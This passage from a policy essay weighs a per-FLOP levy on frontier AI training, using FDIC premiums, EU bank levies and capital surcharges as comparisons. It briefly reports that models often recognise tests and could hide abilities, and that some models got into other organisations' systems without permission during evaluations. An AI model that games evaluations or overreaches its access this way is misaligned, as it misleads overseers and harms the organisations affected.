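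Adjusting the rate by trial and error suits AI less well than river pollution. A river authority can measure the water every day and see the effect of a new rate within months. Frontier developers complete only a few very large runs a year, and they order chips and data centres long before they use them, so the response to a new rate could take years to appear. A developer that expected the rate to rise would hurry to train before it did. Because so few developers would pay the levy, each could also influence the next rate through the size of its own run.

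Baumol and Oates's method finds the cheapest way to cut a total, such as all the pollution in a river, but the danger from AI may depend mainly on the most capable model. In that case, the size of the largest run matters more than the total, and a uniform charge may mostly cut the smaller runs of companies behind the frontier. The surcharge on runs larger than any before would target the largest runs more directly, and the government could adjust its rate in the same way.

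The target would also need regular revision. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a largest run that doubled in compute over a year would be equivalent to one about six times as large using the previous year's methods. Limiting that growth to a doubling would mean shrinking the largest run by a third every year. Few governments would choose so strict a target at the start, and one that began with a looser target would have to tighten it without seeing the harm it was trying to prevent.

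## Charging safer developers less

A flat levy of $1 million per block does not reward developers for taking more care. Suppose two developers each plan the stylised run of 10^27 FLOP, and one also spends $40 million on guarding the model against theft and paying outsiders to test it. Both owe a levy of $100 million, so the careful developer spends $1.14 billion in all and the other spends $1.1 billion. The $40 million difference is the same as it would be without the levy.

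Risk weights can make a careful developer's training run cost less than a rival's, even when it would otherwise cost more. If the careful developer has a weight of 0.5 and its rival a weight of 2, their runs cost $1.09 billion and $1.2 billion, respectively.

| Risk weight | Levy on the run | Cost of one more block, with levy | Most the developer would spend to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 million | $10.5 million | – |
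| 1 | $100 million | $11 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $12 million | $150 million |

A developer with a risk weight of 2 would pay up to $150 million for anything that lowered the weight to 0.5, whether or not it made the model safer. Most of the problems with risk weights arise because a lower weight doesn't always mean a safer model.

The size of the reward also depends on the rate per block. At $1 million per block, the levy is right if the run raises the probability of catastrophe by about one in 34 million. Halving that risk is worth $50 million to everyone else, which is what the developer saves when its weight falls from 1 to 0.5. But if the true figure is one in a million, halving the risk is worth $1.7 billion and the developer saves only $50 million. It would turn down a $100 million safety programme that halved the risk, even though the benefit to others would be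 17 times the cost. A low rate may still slow training a little, but the savings from a lower weight will not cover much safety work.

Safety work also could not replace the charge on size. In Gan's model of three racing labs, raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent if the labs keep racing.

A lower weight also makes the next block cheaper, so the developer will tend to train a larger model. That is the right outcome if its blocks are less dangerous, but if it has only learned to look careful, the discount encourages it to do a larger dangerous run. A government worried about this could instead take a fixed sum off the bill, such as $50 million regardless of the size of the run, and leave the price of the next block at $11 million.

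### How the FDIC sets its premiums

US deposit insurance has charged riskier banks more since 1993. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, using a fund that banks pay into. For almost 60 years all banks paid the same rate, so safer banks subsidised riskier ones. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry et al., 2020) describes the system that replaced the flat rate.

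The FDIC's first system of risk-based premiums sorted banks into nine groups, combining three levels of capital with three levels of ratings from government examiners. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings. The FDIC considered using only published figures but decided that examiners, who are in regular contact with banks, knew more. It also used the capital ratio so that a weak bank's premium would fall as soon as it raised capital.

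The staff later checked how often banks in each group had failed.

| System | Group of banks | Premium per $100 when the system began | Share that failed within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 grid | Safest of nine boxes | 23 cents | 0.77% |
| 1993 grid | Riskiest of nine boxes | 31 cents | 28.84% |
| 2007 categories | Safest quarter of the lowest-risk category | 5 cents | 0.51% |
| 2007 categories | Riskiest quarter of the lowest-risk category | Up to 7 cents | 4.57% |
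| 2007 categories | Highest-risk category | 43 cents | 60.60% |

In both systems, the FDIC ranked banks by risk in roughly the right order, but its charges differed much too little. The riskiest banks in the 1993 grid failed about 37 times as often as the safest but paid a third more. These failure rates cover banks from 1985 to 2000, classified as if the grid had existed throughout.

The FDIC deliberately kept the gap between safe and risky banks' premiums narrow. Its fund had run low and most banks were in the safest category, so that category had to supply most of the money. Premiums that fully reflected risk might also have pushed weak banks into failure, at the fund's expense. An AI levy could vary more with risk. A corrective tax doesn't have to fill a fund, and the government would have no depositors to repay if a high risk weight led a developer to give up frontier training.

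Congress then removed most of the limited differences in premiums. Under a 1996 law, the FDIC could not charge well-capitalised, highly rated banks anything once the fund reached 1.25 percent of insured deposits. About 95 percent of banks paid nothing for the next ten years, including more than 1,100 new banks that had never paid a premium, although new banks fail more often than established ones. In 2006, shortly before the financial crisis, Congress restored the FDIC's power to charge every bank. A levy on AI training would face the same pressure to exempt most payers after several years without a disaster, especially if lawmakers had presented it as a way to build up a fund.

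Since 2016 the FDIC has used a formula to set rates for small banks that are at least five years old. The formula, which LegalFix reproduces, uses seven financial ratios, including the bank's capital relative to its assets, its bad loans and its growth over the past year, and an average of the examiners' ratings. The FDIC multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results to a constant. The examiners' overall rating then sets a minimum and a maximum rate, so a bank they rate poorly cannot get the lowest rate by having good ratios.

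According to the Kansas City Fed, the formula now produces rates between 5 and 32 cents per $100 for established community banks. The FDIC applies these rates to roughly everything a bank owes. A bank with $5 billion of such liabilities would pay $2.5 million a year at the lowest rate and $16 million at the highest.

Large banks have a scorecard. It converts the average examiners' rating, C, into points with an equation that appears in CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix B to Subpart A of Part 327* of the banking regulations:

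points = 25 + (20/3) × (C² − 1)

A rating of 1 gives 25 points, a rating of 2 gives 45 and a rating of 3 gives 78, so each step to a worse rating adds more points than the last. Other measures include short-term funding and the likely loss to the FDIC if the bank failed.

Too few large banks had failed for the FDIC to work out from history which risk measures mattered. Its staff instead ranked the large banks by their own judgement of how risky each was at the end of 2009, then chose the measures that would have predicted that ranking three years earlier. A levy on frontier training would apply to even fewer firms, and regulators would have no past crisis to inform their ranking.

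In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting large banks' rates by up to one cent per $100 if they took steps to share information that would help it manage and sell them after a failure (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The full cent is worth $50 million a year to a bank with $500 billion of liabilities, the same as the reward for moving from 1 to 0.5 on the stylised run. The FDIC can also check whether a bank has taken this precaution.

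### What goes wrong with scores

A formula can be least accurate just before it is needed most. Very few banks failed in the years before 2006, so the FDIC built its earlier formula for small banks to predict downgrades by examiners, which were more common. Garnett and colleagues report how well that formula and the 2016 one would have separated banks that later failed from those that did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On 2006 data, the earlier formula scores 0.35 and the 2016 formula 0.70. On 2009 data, with the crisis under way, they score 0.90 and 0.94.

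The later formula did better partly because the FDIC estimated it from data that included the crisis. The earlier formula's poor score for 2006 is more useful for AI. A government that tuned its weights to minor incidents, because nothing worse had happened, would be repeating the earlier formula's method.

Banks can also change the figures the formula uses without changing the risk. The FDIC's 2007 formula left out the money that banks set aside for bad loans because banks could have cut their premiums by setting aside less, which would have made them weaker.

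The capital surcharges on the largest global banks are the clearest example. They require about 30 banks to hold extra capital, which costs them more than borrowed money, so a surcharge works somewhat like a tax. The Basel Committee, where national regulators agree on common standards, scores each bank using about a dozen indicators of its size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other financial firms and how hard it would be to replace. The surcharge is 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229, 1.5 percent from 230 to 329 and 2 percent from 330 to 429, and it rises in further steps above that.

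Many of the indicators are year-end balances. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 335 needs $20 billion of extra capital. If it runs down enough derivatives and short-term loans in December to lower its score to 325, it needs only $15 billion, and it can build them up again in January. Economists at the European Central Bank reported in 2019 that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, and that those with more to gain cut back more. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed making banks report averages over the year instead.

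A developer would save almost nothing on the levy by cutting training compute for a day, because FLOP add up over the whole run. The safety weight would be easier to manipulate. If an inspector visited once a year, a developer could move engineers and chips onto safety work for the month before and move them back afterwards. The weight would therefore have to reflect safety work throughout the run, and some inspections would have to be unannounced.

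The global surcharge has two other features that an AI levy should avoid. It rises in steps, so a ten-point change in a bank's score can be worth $5 billion or nothing, which creates the same bunching as a compute threshold. Each indicator also measures the bank's share of a worldwide total, so if every bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change. If an AI levy's weight compared developers only with one another, the whole industry could become more careless without any developer's levy rising.

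### Risk weights proposed for AI

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, comes closest to proposing a weighted levy. It applies a risk multiplier to tradable permits for compute, but the multiplier would work the same way on a tax. The multiplier would be based on independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards and of the risk of misuse. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need half as many permits per unit of compute. Regulators would audit at random and set penalties high enough that evasion would cost more than compliance.

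Christoph does not say which evaluations would count or how far the multiplier would range, and those are the hard parts. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that risk-weighted banking rules already face trade-offs between what regulators can measure and what banks can game. Even so, Christoph argues that imperfect pricing works better than none, noting that emissions covered by the European Union's carbon market have fallen by about 47 percent despite the market's bad start.

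That record supports a flat charge more than a weighted one. Every factory in the carbon market pays the same price for a tonne of carbon dioxide, so regulators never had to judge whether one company's tonne was half as harmful as another's. Regulators would have to make that kind of judgement to set risk weights for AI training.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses a formula instead of judgement to estimate each company's riskiness. The formula is for sharing out legal liability. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay the damages, the other frontier companies would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from compute, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI products, and cites the FDIC's formulas as the precedent.

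The formula's three inputs, compute, parameters and revenue, are easy to audit, but they measure a developer's size and reveal little about how careful it is. Two developers with the same inputs would get the same share even if one did nothing to stop people from stealing its models. A bank can improve its FDIC ratios by making better loans or raising capital. Friedman wants the formula to reward safer conduct, but a developer could improve its standing mainly by shrinking. Revenue is a particularly poor guide to a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research. A training levy also already charges for compute, so including compute in the weight would count it twice.

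### What could feed a weight now

Tests of a model's dangerous abilities come closest to measuring the harm. But the levy is due before the model exists, and a developer that would pay more after an alarming result has a reason not to test. One way around both problems is to charge every developer at a weight of 2 and refund the difference later. The developer of the stylised run would pay $200 million in advance and get back up to $150 million once outside testers had examined the finished model. A developer that refused outside testing would get no refund, and so would pay the most.

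The refund would also give the developer a strong reason to train the model to pass the tests. Models often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in use. This is less of a problem for tests of what a model can do than for tests of how it tends to behave, although a model could also hide an ability.

Security audits are more reliable because they don't depend on the model's cooperation. An auditor can check who has access to the files that contain the model, try to steal them, and look at how the company would notice a dishonest employee. Security also reduces the risk of theft, which a charge on compute does not address. But a company could secure a model perfectly and still lose control of it, so a good security audit alone should not justify a weight of 0.5.

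Audits of AI companies' safety controls are about to begin in the United States. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of protection. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should assess them independently, and a board committee should oversee it all.

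A weight could use the third layer, since an auditor who reports on whether a developer's controls work measures care instead of size. But the accord is voluntary and gives few details. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in December to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The companies also write those standards themselves. Gan points out that even if the audits go well, they leave the labs as free to race as before.

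The companies choose and presumably pay their own auditors. This becomes much more dangerous once an audit determines how much tax a company owes. An auditor whose report was worth $150 million to the client would be under heavy pressure to make it favorable, and the client could hire a different auditor the next year. A government that wanted to use the reports should pay the auditors itself and assign them, as regulators assign examiners to banks.

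A June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a section on audits by independent verification organisations. Statutory audits with published criteria would be a much firmer basis for a tax than the accord, because developers must be able to see how to earn a lower weight and courts must be able to review the decision. The administration's other voluntary scheme would not meet these requirements because, according to the Center for American Progress, officials finalised it in August and declined to publish it.

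Incident records have the advantage of describing events that actually happened. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents too. Suppose each reported case added 0.1 to a developer's weight. Anthropic's four cases would add $40 million to its levy on the stylised run, while a company that had never looked for such cases would pay nothing extra.

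The FDIC's decision to leave out loan-loss reserves is the right model. A developer's own reports should not raise its weight. Incidents that outsiders discover could raise it, and raise it more if the developer knew about them and did not report them. This rule would make honest reporting cheaper than concealment, but it would produce few data points because outsiders rarely see what happens inside a lab.

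### When a crude weight beats a flat charge

Whether an imperfect weight is better than no weight depends on how often auditors judge developers correctly, so Christoph's claim that imperfect pricing is better than none does not settle it. Suppose half of developers are careful and cause $50 million of expected harm per training run, while the other half are careless and cause $200 million. The best flat charge is the average, $125 million, which is off by $75 million for every developer. A weighted levy charges $50 million to developers judged careful and $200 million to those judged careless, so it is exactly right when auditors judge correctly and off by $150 million when they don't.

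The damage from setting a corrective tax at the wrong level grows roughly with the square of the error, so one error of $150 million does about as much damage as four errors of $75 million. The weighted levy is therefore better than the flat one only if auditors misjudge fewer than one developer in four. If they misjudged half of them, the weighted levy would do twice as much damage as the flat one.

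The government can make the weights safer by setting them closer together. If auditors are right 60 percent of the time, a developer they judge careful has a 60 percent chance of doing $50 million of harm and a 40 percent chance of doing $200 million, so the right charge is the expected harm of $110 million. For one they judge careless, it is $140 million. Charges set this way work better than the flat charge whenever the auditors do better than chance, so Christoph's reply holds in this limited form.

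Risk weights that are close together give developers little reason to be careful. With auditors who are right 60 percent of the time, a careful developer would pay $122 million on average and a careless one $128 million. A developer is unlikely to change how it trains a billion-dollar model to save $6 million. With auditors who are right 90 percent of the time, the same method charges $65 million to developers rated careful and $185 million to those rated careless, and being careful saves $96 million on average.

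Accurate safety ratings matter more than a clever formula, and a government could get some evidence of accuracy before any catastrophe by having two teams audit the same developer separately. If each team were right three times in four and their mistakes were independent, they would agree about 62 percent of the time. If they agreed less often than that, their ratings would not be accurate enough to justify weights of 0.5 and 2. If they agreed more often, they might be accurate, or they might be making the same mistake, which is likely if both rely on tests that the model can recognise. Until the teams agree reliably on more than security, the weights should stay close to 1, and rules that directly require security and outside testing would do more for safety than the discount.

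## How banks changed their behaviour when their liabilities were taxed

A levy on training would give developers a reason to train less, to do more of whatever the levy left untaxed and, if safety ratings affected the bill, to take more care. No developer has faced such a levy, so nobody knows how large each response would be, but economists have measured how banks responded when governments taxed their borrowing after 2008.

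### What the levies taxed

By the end of 2012, 14 of the European Union's 27 members had introduced a bank levy. Eleven taxed banks' liabilities. Most of the eleven exempted insured deposits, and all of them exempted equity. This left mainly bonds and loans from other banks and investors, the kind of funding most likely to disappear in a crisis. Hungary taxed assets instead, as Poland did when it introduced a levy in 2016.

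Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2015), in *Can taxes tame the banks?*, compiled the 2012 rates below. Poland's comes from the Tax Foundation.

| Country | What the levy taxed | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Borrowing | 0.036% |
| Germany | Borrowing above €300 million | 0.02% rising to 0.06% |
| Netherlands | Borrowing above €20 billion | 0.044%, half for long-term borrowing |
| United Kingdom | Borrowing above £20 billion | 0.088%, half for long-term borrowing |
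| Slovakia | Borrowing | 0.40% |
| Hungary | Assets, except loans to other banks | 0.15%, then 0.53% above 50 billion forints |
| Poland | Assets | 0.44% |

The International Monetary Fund had promoted these levies to collect more from banks and discourage risky borrowing. Governments gave the two aims different weight. Germany put the money into a fund for dealing with failing banks, while Britain treated it as ordinary revenue. Austria based its levy for 2011 to 2013 on each bank's 2010 balance sheet. This made the revenue predictable, but nothing a bank did in those years could change its bill. A levy on training runs that developers had already finished would likewise raise money without changing those runs.

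The levy rates are low, but so are banks' borrowing costs. If a bank pays 2 percent a year on its borrowing, a levy of 0.05 percent raises that cost by a fortieth. In the stylised AI run, the levy of $1 million per block raises the cost of compute by a tenth, a proportional increase about four times as large.

### More equity and riskier assets

Devereux and colleagues studied the accounts of 2,754 European banks from 2004 to 2012. They compared each bank with its own past and with banks of about the same size in the same year, to avoid mistaking a bank's permanent characteristics, or a shock to all banks of its size, for an effect of the levy. They left out France, Hungary and Slovenia, whose levies did not tax borrowing.

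Banks that faced a levy raised their ratio of equity to assets by about 1.35 percentage points, from an average of 9 percent. They did this mostly by adding equity. Their assets hardly shrank, and there was no sign that they lent less.

The banks' assets also became riskier. Regulators weight each asset by its riskiness to work out how much capital a bank needs, and the average weight rose by about 4 points from 64 percent. As a result, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, which regulators watch most closely, rose by only 0.9 points from about 16 percent. Devereux and colleagues estimate that the riskier assets cancelled about half of the safety gained from the extra equity.

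Banks can manipulate the risk weights on their assets, so the study also used measures that are harder to influence. Banks facing a levy wrote off more bad loans, and their trading returns moved further from those of similar banks. Both results suggest that their assets did become riskier. Among the roughly 120 banks with listed shares, a levy at Germany's top rate reduced daily share price swings by about 10 percent, which suggests that total risk fell despite the riskier assets.

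The fall in total risk is the less certain of the two findings. When Devereux and colleagues compared banks only with others in the same part of Europe, the rise in equity shrank to 0.5 points, asset weights still rose by 2.4 points, and the effect on the capital ratio disappeared. In a 2013 draft, which used more banks and fewer years, they estimated the rise in equity at 1 to 1.5 points. *Can taxes tame the banks?*, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2019, refers cautiously in its abstract to "any reduction in total risk".

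The levy also seems too small to explain the rise in equity, unless banks were nearly indifferent between equity and borrowing. At a rate of 0.05 percent, a bank with €1 trillion of assets that replaced €13.5 billion of borrowing with equity would save €6.75 million a year in tax. If equity cost even one percentage point a year more than borrowing, the switch would cost the bank €135 million a year. Regulators and investors were also pressing banks to hold more equity in those years, and comparing countries with and without levies doesn't remove the effect of that pressure if it was stronger in the countries with levies. On the other hand, Devereux and colleagues point out that banks' response was in line with earlier estimates of how they react to corporate taxes.

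### Why extra equity led to extra risk

Suppose a bank has €100 of assets, half in loans and half in government bonds. Its regulator counts the loans in full and the bonds as riskless, so the bank's €5 of equity gives it a capital ratio of 10 percent. The legal minimum is 8 percent, and the bank is satisfied with its 2-point cushion. A levy then makes borrowing more expensive, and the bank replaces €1 of borrowing with equity.

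| | Equity | Loans | Government bonds | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | €5 | €50 | €50 | 10% |
| More equity, same assets | €6 | €50 | €50 | 12% |
| Part of the cushion used up | €6 | €55 | €45 | 10.9% |
| All of the extra cushion used up | €6 | €60 | €40 | 10% |

In the second row the cushion is twice as large as the bank wanted, so the bank moves some money from government bonds into loans, which pay more. In the third row the bank is still safer than before the levy, but it has lost more than half of the improvement.

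In the model that Devereux and colleagues use, how far the bank moves into loans depends on whether its lenders expect the government to rescue it. Lenders who could lose their money charge a riskier bank more, which discourages the move. If lenders are certain of a rescue, they charge the same whatever the bank does. Only the regulator's penalty for falling below the minimum then limits the bank's risk, so the bank returns to its old cushion, as in the last row, and takes as much risk as it did before the levy, though in a different form.

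Nobody can observe how likely lenders think a rescue is, so Devereux and colleagues divided the banks by their 2008 capital ratios. The better-capitalised half, which least needed to change, added more equity after a levy and became safer. The weaker half added less equity and took more additional risk in their assets. Some estimates also show a fall in the weaker banks' total risk, but it mostly disappears with further controls.

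### Where other studies disagree

*Taxing Bank Leverage* (Célérier, Kick and Ongena, 2018) examines liability taxes in seven European countries and a 2005 Belgian reform that let companies deduct a notional interest payment on their equity. Both kinds of reform make borrowing more expensive relative to equity. When the relative cost of borrowing rose by one percentage point, banks raised their equity by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points of assets and the share of their assets in loans by 2 to 5 points.

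Célérier and colleagues used German loan records to check that the extra loans came from banks' willingness to lend. German companies borrow from both German and foreign banks, so the same company could have one lender that faced a reform and another that didn't. Foreign lending by the affected banks grew by about 20 percent for each percentage point of extra cost.

Both studies find that banks added equity and that the average risk weight on their assets rose. They differ on whether the new assets were riskier. Célérier and colleagues argue that capital rules had pushed banks away from ordinary business loans by treating them as much riskier than government bonds, which counted as riskless even when the government was in financial trouble. A bank that sells a troubled government's bonds to lend to sound companies raises its average risk weight but may well become safer. Total risk fell on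 their measures, which compare a bank's equity with the swings in its profits.

Célérier and colleagues found a larger rise in equity at weakly capitalised banks, the opposite of what Devereux and colleagues found. The estimates by Devereux and colleagues imply that a levy of 0.1 percent raises equity by about 1.2 points, while those by Célérier and colleagues imply about a tenth of that. Banks may react strongly to a small new charge and less than proportionately to a large one, but a tenfold gap suggests that at least one study's estimate includes the effect of something besides the tax.

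The design of Germany's bank levy limited how much it raised. *Taxing banks* (Buch, Hilberg and Tonzer, 2014) calculates that it raised €529 million in 2011, less than the government had expected. About 77 percent of banks had too little taxable borrowing to pay anything on that borrowing. The government also capped each bank's bill at 20 percent of its annual earnings. Without the cap, the levy would have raised €1.9 billion. In its first three years, the levy collected €1.8 billion for a fund with a target of €70 billion.

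An AI levy with the same limit would collect little from frontier developers that make no profit. Germany did require banks without earnings to pay at least 5 percent of the calculated levy. Under that rule, an unprofitable developer would owe $5 million on the stylised run instead of $100 million, and the cost of an extra block would hardly affect its decision.

Buch and colleagues found no visible change in banks' taxable borrowing between 2011 and 2012, and no sign of banks gathering just below the €300 million exemption. The lack of gathering is to be expected, because Germany taxed only the borrowing above the exemption. A bank with €310 million of taxable borrowing paid 0.02 percent on the last €10 million, or €2,000. This gives some support for taxing only the compute above an exemption, although we can infer little from such small sums about how a developer would respond if it could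 save millions.

The government settled the details of the levy in July 2011 but charged it on balance sheets from 2010, so banks had little chance to prepare for the first bill. After the levy, banks above the threshold had about 6 percent fewer loans outstanding, relative to banks below it, than the earlier pattern implied. Their new lending didn't change significantly, and they offered companies higher interest on deposits, which the levy didn't tax.

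These results are fragile. An earlier version of the paper by Buch and colleagues, from February 2014, reported no effect on lending at the average bank, and lower deposit rates at the banks the levy affected most. In 2021 slides, Célérier and colleagues reported that loans from banks subject to the German levy grew about 3.5 percentage points faster than other banks' loans, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. The result was much less favourable for banks that used their own models to set the weights on their assets. *Taxing Banks Leverage and Syndicated Lending* (Burietz, Ongena and Picault, 2022) compared banks across countries and found that those facing a levy supplied more of the large loans that several banks make together. It is therefore unclear whether the levies reduced lending.

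### A small levy against a large tax break

Other taxes can cancel the effect of a corrective tax. In most countries, companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits but not payments to shareholders, so corporate tax encourages them to borrow. If a bank borrows at 2 percent and pays corporate tax at 30 percent, each €100 of debt saves it 60 cents of tax a year. A levy of 0.1 percent takes back 10 cents of that, and most European levies were lower.

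Bremus, Schmidt and Tonzer (2020, *Interactions between bank levies and corporate taxes*) used the balance sheets of EU banks from 2006 to 2014 to test whether the effect of a levy depends on the corporate tax rate. In countries with an average corporate tax rate, about 30 percent, introducing a levy reduced borrowing by 0.4 percentage points of assets. In countries with the lowest rate, 10 percent, it reduced borrowing by 3 percentage points, which increased the average bank's equity by almost a third. In countries with the highest rates, the effect was not statistically significant.

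Governments already support AI development through tax relief for research and data centres. A research credit worth 10 percent of the cost of compute would pay the developer of the stylised run $100 million, the same amount as the levy. The next block would again cost $10 million, so the developer would have no reason to leave it out. A government that introduced a levy would have to exclude frontier training from such relief or set the levy rate high enough to offset it.

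### A charge that covered only some banks

The United States has no European-style bank levy. The Obama administration proposed one in 2010, but Congress never passed it. However, a change in deposit insurance had a similar effect. Until April 2011, the FDIC charged banks according to their domestic deposits. Congress then required it to charge them on total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly everything they owe. The change reduced the charge on deposits and introduced one on wholesale funding, which is money banks borrow from other financial companies.

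The new charge covered banks with a US charter but missed nearly all the American branches of foreign banks, because the FDIC generally doesn't insure them. *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks' managed liabilities* (Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire, 2013) shows how this favoured the foreign branches. The Federal Reserve was paying banks 0.25 percent a year on the money they kept with it. An exempt branch that borrowed overnight at 0.18 percent and left the money there earned 0.07 percent. An American bank paying an FDIC charge of 0.10 percent lost 0.03 percent on the same transaction.

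American banks quickly shifted their funding toward deposits, which rose from 66.7 percent of their assets in September 2010 to 72.6 percent at the end of 2011, and by almost 20 percentage points at the five largest banks. American banks also repaid much of what they had borrowed from their own offices abroad. Among the banks it covered, the charge worked well, because deposits are much less likely than wholesale funding to be withdrawn suddenly.

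The risky kind of funding moved from banks that the FDIC charged to foreign branches, which it didn't charge. The Federal Reserve was then buying $600 billion of government bonds with newly created reserves, which only banks could hold. Foreign branches took up most of these reserves and paid for them with money from abroad. Kreicher and colleagues call the effect of this shift on global stability "at best ambiguous".

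The bond purchases complicate the evidence. They created some of the new deposits, since people who sold bonds received money in their bank accounts, and they made the shift to foreign branches happen much faster. The danger was still hypothetical in 2013, because foreign banks held plenty of reserves to use in a run. But the foreign branches were already competing in the same American markets, and the charge gave them an advantage without their having to move.

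### From taxed compute to untaxed compute

AI developers already use substitutes for large training runs, such as longer thinking time and distillation. These methods spread because they work, without any levy. Nobody has measured how readily developers would switch, so any estimate of how much further a levy would push them is an inference.

Suppose a developer can build an equally capable system in two ways. It can train with 100 blocks of compute for $1 billion, or train with 60 blocks for $600 million and spend another $420 million on letting the model think for longer when it answers. Without a levy, it chooses the larger run because it is $20 million cheaper. A levy of $1 million per block raises the cost of the larger run to $1.1 billion and the alternative to $1.08 billion, so the developer switches. Training compute falls by 40 percent, but if the danger comes from what the system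 can do, the levy barely improves safety because the system is just as capable.

Banks took more risk in their assets because extra equity gave them more room under their capital rules. The AI developer, by contrast, switches from training to thinking time because they are two ways of making the same product. This is closer to the American banks' switch from wholesale funding to deposits. That switch was an improvement because deposits are safer, and the developer's switch would also help if thinking time were less dangerous than training. For example, a developer can cut off a customer's access to thinking time but can't recover a stolen model.

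Substitution also changes the right rate. If a block causes $1 million of expected harm, and a developer who gives it up does something else that causes $500,000 of harm, giving up the block prevents only $500,000 of harm. The best levy on the block is therefore $500,000, unless the government also taxes the substitute. If the substitute is as harmful as the block, the best levy is zero. Devereux and colleagues estimated that about half of the gain in safety disappeared, so a regulator who ignored the banks' response would have expected about twice the benefit that it got.

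Devereux and colleagues conclude that bank levies would work better if they taxed risky assets as well as risky borrowing. The same reasoning supports taxing the compute used to run powerful models as well as the compute used to train them. Even a low rate on running them would help, because the developer's choice depends on the difference between the two charges. In the example, a 5 percent levy on the extra $420 million would add $21 million to the cost of switching, just enough to make the developer stay with the large run and pay the full training levy.

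### From one large run to several small ones

Even without a levy, companies train families of models of different sizes and use them together. A levy would add a reason to split one large run into several small ones only if the exemption applied to each run rather than to each company.

German banks did not cluster just below the exemption threshold, which is reassuring but limited evidence. A developer that could avoid a $10 million bill by stopping training one block earlier would have a much stronger reason to do so than a German bank that could save €2,000.

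### From safety spending to capability

There is no evidence yet that developers respond to a tax by cutting safety work, so everything here is inferred from banks. The inference has some basis because several frontier developers have published policies that let them release a more dangerous model once specified safeguards are in place. Such a policy works somewhat like a capital rule in that it sets a level of risk the company considers acceptable, and a company well below that level could take more risk without exceeding it.

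If the levy persuades a developer to train a somewhat less capable model, the developer's policy may then require less testing or weaker security, and the developer can put the savings into capability research. This is the move from the second row of the bank table to the third, with safeguards instead of equity. A risk weight could cause the opposite sequence, in which the developer improves its security to earn a lower levy and then uses the improvement to justify giving its model more autonomy.

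Banks increased their risk less when their lenders could lose money. AI developers face no equivalent restraint on extinction risk, because investors have no reason to price it in. In this respect, every frontier developer resembles a bank that is sure of a rescue, and in the model such a bank cancels the levy's entire benefit. The comparison is too pessimistic if developers' staff and founders care about catastrophe for its own sake, but it may be accurate for a developer whose leaders think the danger is imaginary.

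Capital rules also gave banks a reason to hold more government bonds, including those of governments that might not repay, because the rules counted these bonds as riskless. If a levy exempted safety research, developers would have a similar reason to describe as much of their training as possible as safety research. Reinforcement learning that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, so a tax inspector would struggle to say which purpose it served. A cap on the exemption, such as 10 percent of a developer's training compute, would limit how much training could escape the levy this way.

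### Moving the run or the company

A government can tax activity inside its borders, the worldwide activity of its own companies, or both. Germany's bank levy covered the foreign branches of German banks but not their foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies. If a training levy followed the same rule, a developer could avoid it by setting up a subsidiary abroad and training there.

Britain's levy originally covered the worldwide balance sheets of banks with headquarters in the country, while foreign banks paid only on their British operations. British banks could not reduce the levy by moving business abroad, but they could by moving their headquarters. HSBC, which earned most of its profits in Asia, paid about $1.1 billion under the levy in 2014 and announced a review of its location the following year. In July 2015 the government said it would cut the rate in steps and, from 2021,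 charge British banks only on their UK balance sheets. HSBC decided in February 2016 to stay in London. It might have stayed without these changes, but the threat that it would leave helped to bring them about.

A frontier developer could make the same threat. It could move its training runs abroad if the levy covered only domestic training, or threaten to relocate the company if the levy covered its training everywhere. A worldwide levy is probably the stronger design, because a company's staff, investors and government contracts are harder to move than a training run.

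Climate policy offers more evidence on relocation. Carbon leakage occurs when a carbon price in one country causes emissions to rise elsewhere. Models have often predicted that 5% to 25% of the emissions reduction would reappear abroad, but studies of the European Union's carbon market have mostly found little or no leakage. However, permits were cheap for years, and the EU gave many of them free to the industries most likely to move, so these studies are weak evidence about a high tax without exemptions.

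Training is in some ways easier to move than cement production. A finished model costs almost nothing to transport, and training, unlike serving customers, can be done far from users. Taxes already affect where companies build data centres. By 2025, more than 30 American states had exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract them. OpenAI announced plans that year for a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, so frontier developers are building abroad even without a levy.

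The stylised run needs 200,000 chips in use for nearly five months, and few sites in the world can provide that. A developer with a suitable site at home would be unlikely to build another abroad to save $100 million a run, but the levy would have more influence on where it built its next site. Relocation would therefore probably be slow at first, and even if no developer moved early on, some might still move later.

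### Would the frontier move to less careful developers?

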